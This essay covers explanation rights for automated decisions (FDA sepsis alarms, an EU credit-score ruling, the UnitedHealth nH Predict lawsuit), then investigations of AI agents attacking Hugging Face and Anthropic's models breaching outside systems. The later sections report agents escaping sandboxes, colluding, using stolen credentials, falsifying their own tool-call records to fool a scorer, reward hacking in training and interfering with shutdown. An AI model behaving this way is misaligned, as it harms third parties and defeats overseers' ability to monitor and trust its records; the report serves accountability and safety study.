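For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, what data they used and how well the software performed. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. The condition does not require access to the model's internals, but general information may not be enough. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the suggestion.

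This condition is based on the assumption that professionals won't rely too much on advice if they can review the basis for it. Jabbour's study gives some reason to doubt that, and the FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. The agency thinks this bias is worse when a decision is urgent, because there is little time to consider anything else. It therefore does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, however well the software's advice is explained.

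The FDA would not enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from factors such as smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the agency would regulate it. The FDA's guidance lists sepsis alarm software as a device. The guidance is not legally binding, and it does not settle when a decision counts as time-critical, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes. The law firm found that the 2026 revision moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth without changing the overall approach.

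When clinicians have no time to check an alarm's reasoning, the FDA thus relies on its own review of the evidence. On 30 April 2026 it cleared a sepsis alarm from the company Bayesian Health. The clearance documents, which Innolitics (2026) reproduces, describe a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The alarm caught 79.4% of sepsis cases and correctly stayed silent for 89.5% of the others. About 3% of the patients had sepsis, so among 1,000 patients it would flag about 24 of the 30 with sepsis and 102 of the 970 without it:

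24 / (24 + 102) ≈ 19%

Only 11.7% of the individual flags were right. Most patients do not have sepsis, so even a fairly accurate alarm will produce mostly false flags, and explaining the model would not change that.

The evidence that the system saves lives is encouraging but limited. CIDRAP cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and the patients whose alerts they ignored may have differed in other ways.

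Bayesian Health's alarm also shows clinicians a summary of factors that may have contributed to each flag. The documents state that nobody has validated the alarm for children, patients on maternity wards, people who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes or trauma patients who are not yet stable. For those patients, this simpler information may be more useful than the summary, because a doctor on a maternity ward, for example, can act on it without knowing how the model works.

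## How people challenge an automated refusal of credit or care

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that she had a right to an explanation. In the United States, families are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they say cut short elderly patients' care. They allege that hardly any patients appealed, but that about 90% of those who did won. The Austrian woman lacked an explanation she could use, but the American patients may have needed a workable appeal more than an explanation. The EU's presumptions of defect would not help in either case, because they help people win compensation for harm and do not reverse a refusal.

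### The credit score in the Austrian case

The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the woman, called CK in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how it had reached its result. The agency replied that it did not have to tell her more because the rest was a trade secret.

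In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had not explained enough. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the phone company had refused her on the grounds that she could not afford €10 a month.

The 2019 decision became final, but Vienna's city authorities, who had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. She challenged them in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. This included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The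 Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the agency had to disclose under EU law.

### What the agency had to tell her

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. It also generally lets them contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. The Court of Justice found that people cannot use these rights properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and easily understood form.

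Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either one. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from giving an explanation. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how.

The words "actually applied" mattered to CK because the agency seemed to have explained a different result from the one that led the phone company to refuse her a contract. If the Vienna court confirms this, the agency must explain how it produced the assessment the company used. Thomas's "acceptable story" would not be enough if it were false, because CK cannot contest a decision by rebutting reasons that did not produce it.

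The court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that wants to withhold such information from an applicant must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot make that a general rule in advance. Under the court's approach, an official can check the formula while the applicant gets a plain account of it. But the applicant then depends on the official to notice errors she cannot see, and Vienna's authorities had accepted an explanation that seemed to contradict the refusal.

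Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the industry's trade association about the ruling within two weeks. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since confirmed that the right applies only when there is an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly serious effect. The possibility of such an effect is not enough. Someone who wants to understand her score before applying for a mortgage may therefore have to wait until a bank has refused her.

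### What a counterfactual explanation tells an applicant

The Court of Justice suggested that an agency might satisfy the law by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had proposed explanations of this kind to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result in future. Their method looks for a small change to the applicant's data that would produce the result she wants. It searches for new data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

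λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises new data that don't produce this score, and d measures how far the new data are from her own. The search increases λ until the score is close enough to y′. The lender can then tell her what would have had to change without revealing the model.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60 under this invented formula:

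score = 50 + (monthly income / €100) + 4 × (years at current address) − 15 × (missed payments) − 12 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode

An applicant earns €2,400 a month, has lived at her address for two years, has one missed payment on record and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is

50 + 24 + 8 − 15 − 12 = 55

so the lender refuses her. Any of four changes would have been enough.

| Change | New score | What she could do about it |
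|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,900 | 60 | Find better-paid work or ask for more hours |
| Three years and three months at her address | 60 | Wait 15 months and apply again |
| No missed payment | 70 | Check the record and dispute it if it is wrong |
| An address in an unlisted postcode | 67 | Ask whether the postcode rule is lawful |

A lender that gives only the nearest counterfactual has to decide how to compare €500 with 15 months. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that item typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €600 and time at an address by three years, the distances are

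500 / 600 ≈ 0.83 and 1.25 / 3 ≈ 0.42

Of these two, the lender would tell her only that she needed another 15 months at her address. This is true, and she can act on it. But if the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she will wait more than a year instead of correcting the record. If most people in the listed postcodes belong to one ethnic minority, the rule may be unlawful discrimination, and she will not learn that the rule exists.

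Even a counterfactual about the right factor can hide a mistake. Suppose the lender's policy is to count only payments missed in the past three years, but a programming error makes the system count all of them. The applicant's only missed payment was nine years ago. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have been approved if she hadn't missed it, and she may conclude that the refusal was her own fault. If the lender had told her that it deducts 15 points for each payment missed in the past three years, she would have seen the error at once.

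Counterfactuals can also be bad advice, because they usually change one item and leave the rest alone. If the applicant moves to an unlisted postcode, her time at her current address falls to zero and her score becomes

50 + 24 + 0 − 15 = 59

She would have moved house and still be one point short.

The lender could avoid most of these problems by giving her the whole table. That is easy with four factors, but with hundreds of interacting factors, the table would be as hard to read as the formula. A judge may not find counterfactuals much easier. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research showing that counterfactuals are not intuitive to judges and do little to help them understand a legal case.

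### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

The right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, as Prighter's text of *Chapter 9* sets out.

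Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules for classifying the listed systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

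Few people may be able to use Article 86 before December 2027. The amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The most natural reading is that this exemption covers every credit-scoring system operating today, so a lender that keeps its old system could avoid Article 86 well beyond 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until Article 86 applies, someone in CK's position can still rely on the GDPR.

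### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In a lawsuit over its Medicare Advantage plans, UnitedHealth argues that people, not software, decided when to end patients' care. Medicare Advantage is publicly funded health cover provided by private insurers, mainly to people over 65. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Wendell Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

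In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the families blame nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to refuse care. UnitedHealth says its medical directors make the decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

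According to the complaint, patients who appealed got about 90% of these refusals overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People often repeat the first figure as the algorithm's error rate, which it cannot establish. If both allegations are correct, 100,000 refusals would lead to

100,000 × 0.002 = 200 appeals, of which 200 × 0.90 = 180 succeed

Suppose patients appeal 200 of 100,000 refusals, and 180 of those 200 are overturned. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share is probably below the 90% overturned on appeal.

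Wendell Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Because high reversal rates are common among insurers, the alleged 90% reversal rate is weak evidence of a fault specific to nH Predict.

The families sued on seven grounds under state law. In February 2025 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of these claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The court also excused the families from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing because it judged that doing so would be futile.

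The surviving legal claims rest on UnitedHealth's promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. In March 2026 a magistrate judge used this promise to decide what UnitedHealth must disclose. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of its AI review board's oversight and of how it paid, evaluated and disciplined staff who recommended how much care patients should get. It does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules, because the judge was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims.

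The judge was probably right, given the claims that remained. UnitedHealth may have kept its promise if a doctor reviewed each patient properly, or broken it if staff simply followed the algorithm, regardless of how accurate the predictions were. The families therefore need an organisational explanation more than a mechanism explanation. A claim that the predictions were inaccurate would have made the program's data and rules much more relevant.

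Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, and the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class. In August 2026 the families' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

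### Whether patients lacked an explanation or a usable appeal

If the alleged reversal rate is right, patients could usually win without knowing how nH Predict worked, because the question in an appeal is whether the patient still needs care. Her medical records and doctors are better evidence of that than the program's workings. The patients' bigger problem was reaching an appeal. A person recovering from a broken leg has to notice the deadline, gather records and perhaps pay for care while waiting. The court's finding of futility also suggests that Medicare's full appeals process did not offer the families an adequate remedy.

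A simple explanation might still have led more patients to appeal. A patient who believes a doctor has examined her file may accept the decision. She has more reason to object if she learns that her cover ends on day 19 because a program predicted that date from other patients' records. Her own doctor could then point out how she differs from those patients, for instance that she lives alone and cannot yet climb stairs. The insurer could give this explanation from its records, without studying the algorithm.

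Mansi and colleagues argue that people affected by an AI decision often need information about their legal rights as well as about the system. They point out that companies have a reason to make explanations useful to a system's operators, but not to the people it refuses. A notice to patients could state how to appeal, who will review the case and how often appeals succeed. The success rate might do more than any description of the algorithm to persuade a patient that an appeal is worth the effort, but an insurer that saves money on unchallenged refusals has little reason to include it. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether such notices work.

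### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh thinks people are owed explanations even if better appeals would reverse more decisions. In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), she bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to represent their interests and values to decision-makers, and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily leave. She argues that protecting this interest requires explanations of both the causes of a decision and its justification, based on the rules behind it, and that the burden is tolerable.

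In the invented credit case, the applicant would learn from the causal part that the lender deducts 12 points for her postcode, and from the normative part why the lender considers that fair. A single counterfactual about her income gives her neither piece of information. It helps her adjust to the system, but she cannot use it to argue that the system should change.

Others doubt that a general right is the best way to protect people. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. She would judge them by their outcomes instead. An auditor could compare how often a lender refuses equally reliable borrowers from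 different postcodes, and might find discrimination that no single applicant could detect. But the audit would not tell an applicant that the lender had attributed someone else's missed payment to her.

Human review can correct that kind of error, and the alleged success of nH Predict appeals is a good reason to put it first. But it works only if the reviewer is free to disagree with the software. According to Wendell Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. A reviewer working to that target could give little weight to a patient's own circumstances.

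Nominal human review could leave people in Europe worse off. If an employee approves each refusal without really examining it, a company can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply. The person would then lose the explanation, and the review would not change the refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act should close much of this gap once people can rely on it.

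The right to contest a decision is more valuable than an explanation when an independent reviewer can re-examine the facts, as in a dispute over whether a patient can walk. When the dispute is about the rule itself, the person has to know the rule, and Vredenburgh's argument is much stronger. Taylor's objection remains serious for large neural networks, which may not follow any rule short enough to state. A lender could respond by using a simpler model for decisions that people must be able to challenge. Interpretability research would help if it could produce an accurate summary of what a network relies on, but the applicant would need someone independent to check it.

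Experts who work on these rules also separate the two kinds of explanation. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 specialists in AI regulation and design. They asked each one to consider a French welfare-fraud detection algorithm from the point of view of a claimant it had flagged and of the agency using it. The researchers distinguished descriptive from normative explanations, courts from other channels for a complaint, and individual from collective challenges. They recruited participants partly through their own contacts, and the interviews cannot show which explanations, channels or types of challenge help claimants most.

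CK pursued her case alone, and more than five years passed between the Austrian court's 2019 decision in her favour and the Court of Justice's ruling. Few people would pursue a case alone for that long over a €10 phone contract. The families suing UnitedHealth want to represent other patients too, which would spread the cost and could help people who never appealed. They can also ask for evidence about UnitedHealth's targets and staff across thousands of cases, which a patient appealing her own refusal would be unlikely to see.

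## How outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers in to see its records, whereas the families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get that company's records. The researchers worked out what most of the agents had done and what they were trying to achieve. They also found that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions.

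Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only the flaw named in its instructions. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and OpenAI was not trying to test Hugging Face's defences.

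According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents left one another messages and reached the internet through a shared service meant to supply them with software packages. They found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its data-processing servers and download four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

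Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

### What each party needed to know

Hugging Face had to find out how far the intruders had got, shut them out and identify them. It locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, still without knowing who was responsible. Its analysts counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the company contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

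OpenAI and Hugging Face identified OpenAI's agents as the attackers by comparing records, without needing to know why the agents had attacked. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server.

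OpenAI had to repair its systems and decide whether to keep training the model. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the package service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service, so it rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Correcting that flaw left others in place, as had happened with the Therac-25, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

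OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model, which had done most of the damage, and of its derivatives. It did so a month before it published its account of how training had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI thus answered Thomas's question about one copy or all of them by withdrawing that model and its derivatives while keeping GPT-5.6 Sol in service.

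Lawmakers, too, sought to prevent another such attack without waiting for an explanation. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents, as the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Within days, six members of the House proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. A separate Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model.

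### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers wanted to know the agents' motives. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

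The outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved.

The researchers learned much more as OpenAI gave them more data. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. By the second visit they had about 285, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for a fuller set, and by the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To check that the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more. They discovered the falsified records only on the third visit.

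### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI had not used such a scorer, the agents spent days trying to fool it, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

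According to Platformer, Cotra wrote that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because hiding the answers more securely would not stop an agent from trying to deceive the scorer.

The evidence favours Cotra's account, though not decisively. The researchers used AI to classify the main motives of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. But 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions, so choosing a main motive for each agent took considerable judgement. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

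Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it saw this as social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Chains of thought can mislead, but these findings about motive are more convincing than usual because the agents wrote down plans to cheat and then carried them out. Several gave up their own chance of passing so they could run experiments on the scorer for the other agents.

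### When an agent falsifies its own record

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. Some learned to falsify tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to a program, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls.

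All the falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. They saw no agent use the method to hide the attack on Hugging Face, and no agent managed to erase earlier entries from its real transcript. In their written reasoning, the agents described trying to trick the scorer and rarely mentioned deceiving people. But failing to find a skilful forgery is weak evidence that there were none, because one would look like an ordinary entry, and the researchers' first search for deception had missed even the obvious tests.

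OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report settles this. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

An aircraft's flight recorder can also contain false data if a sensor is faulty. But a sensor's errors do not depend on what investigators will look for, and readings from other instruments often reveal them. On Flight 72, one angle-of-attack sensor gave different readings from the other two. An agent, however, can make a false entry consistent with the rest of the log, and it has the most reason to do so where the truth would count against it.

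A second recorder helps much less in that situation. Suppose two recorders each get one entry in 1,000 wrong at random. The chance that both are wrong about the same event is

(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in 1,000,000

If an agent can alter both, it can make them agree on a false account whenever it chooses, and the calculation no longer applies.

Investigators therefore need records from systems that the agent cannot alter. Hugging Face's server logs were valuable because OpenAI's agents had not written them. OpenAI could also log traffic on network equipment outside the agents' machines and immediately copy each entry to a computer that accepts new entries but does not allow existing ones to be changed. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them as critical security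 infrastructure. Developers would have to test that protection, because on 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The model's activations might also help. The agents falsified what their computers had done, but the transcript still contained all the output they saw. Investigators could therefore feed the transcript back into the model and examine its activations for signs that it was treating a command as fake. This would require reliable interpretability tools and access to the model. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had encrypted and closed even to its own researchers.

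### What the two reports leave unanswered

On 28 July, according to its *Updates* page, METR published a post on what such an inquiry should cover. The researchers agreed their terms with OpenAI the next day, and the agreed inquiry left out several of the questions in METR's post, which The Decoder summarised. OpenAI answered some of the omitted questions itself.

| METR's question | Outside researchers | OpenAI |
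|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions? | Answered | Answered |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? Did they deceive or collude? | Answered in detail | Answered more briefly |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Outside the scope | Tested only whether product safeguards made attacks rarer |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | Outside the scope | Answered from its own review |
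| Will the planned repairs deal with the cause? | Outside the scope | Described the repairs and some early tests |

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also reviewed old chains of thought and found that agents probed their surroundings for unintended tools more often as one training run went on. It also found a sharp rise in serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents.

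OpenAI's account is plausible, but OpenAI did not report the best test of it, which would be to retrain the model without the faulty tasks and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR had suggested experiments of this kind. The account describes how the model may have acquired a tendency to cheat, but it does not explain the mechanism by which the model's internals produced the decision to attack Hugging Face.

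Most of OpenAI's repairs do not depend on either explanation. It tightened network access, isolated the agents' machines more strongly and expanded the monitoring of chains of thought. These are barriers like the Therac-25's shutdown circuit. The changes to training, however, will work only if OpenAI has correctly identified what went wrong in training.

Some readers thought the outside inquiry was not independent enough. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite Wijk and colleagues back. Another objected that the researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. The researchers acknowledged that they had caught the model making errors and describing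 the agents too charitably, and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that concern about discouraging companies from allowing future inquiries had influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The restricted scope weakened the investigation more than the redactions did. The researchers say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. But the scope excluded how OpenAI's staff had responded to the early warnings, as well as the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which involved a different internal model.

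The organisational explanation is therefore the least complete. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says it is separately reviewing how it handles them. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Wijk and colleagues lacked the NTSB's legal powers to demand the relevant emails and question the managers, so they had to rely on what OpenAI was willing to share. Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company.

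### Telling misalignment from an innocent error

Researchers in "model forensics" try to determine whether a model that did something harmful was pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend or had merely misunderstood its instructions. A common method is to change one feature of the situation and run the model again, which gives a counterfactual explanation of its behavior.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a test in which AI models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought suggested that it was trying to finish its assigned task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped. The model had probably been resolving a conflict between two instructions rather than trying to preserve itself.

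Misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. The instructions limited each agent to one named flaw, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond their task. Clearer or stricter instructions might still have helped. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. But it changed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered.

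Investigators would learn more by giving the research model only solvable tasks, or by telling it that nobody will check how it obtained the flag. If the attacks stopped in the second case, that would support Cotra's account of the motive. If they continued, investigators would have to look for another motive. The outside researchers could not run either test on the research model.

Experts also disagree about how much weight to put on the agents' choices. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one expert objected to calling such incidents AI "going rogue", since people had built the agents to hack and put them in flawed environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. Both points apply to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible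 hacking tasks with few safeguards, and most of the agents that found the message board during the attack joined in.

Better test design alone is unlikely to prevent a recurrence. METR had already documented 44 incidents, across several developers, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have since investigated incidents of their own. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week test, according to METR. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

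### What an incident report must contain by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it does not have to explain the cause.

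The Hugging Face attack may not have qualified under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified records, so the tampering could count as deception outside such a test. But OpenAI could reasonably dispute that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

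The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, these reports should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. They should also include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, such as the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed. The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not have applied to the unreleased research model.

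The code therefore requires considerably more than SB 53, including the sort of analysis OpenAI gave of the impossible tasks and failed network controls. But a developer can describe inputs, outputs and failed safeguards without studying the model's internals, so neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require an explanation of the mechanism inside the model. They also don't require the developer to say whether the model could have altered the records behind the report.

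## What interpretability added to Anthropic's investigation of its own models

The outside researchers at OpenAI had no access to the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could examine its own models after four of them broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. It read their reasoning, questioned them, replayed the incidents with changes and applied interpretability tools to their activations. The tools gave weak evidence that one model, Mythos 5, was unsure whether it was in a simulation but never wrote this down. Anthropic's remedies would probably have been much the same without these tools.

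### Four break-ins during security tests

The same outside company built all four tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a flag. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. A configuration error had left them with internet access, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

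| Model | What it did outside the test | What it wrote about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
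| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, in four separate runs | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The machine belonged to the exercise |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them. The public repository removed the package within an hour. The early Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to end the task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but another configuration error kept it running.

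Anthropic found the incidents from records alone, though it missed one at first. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

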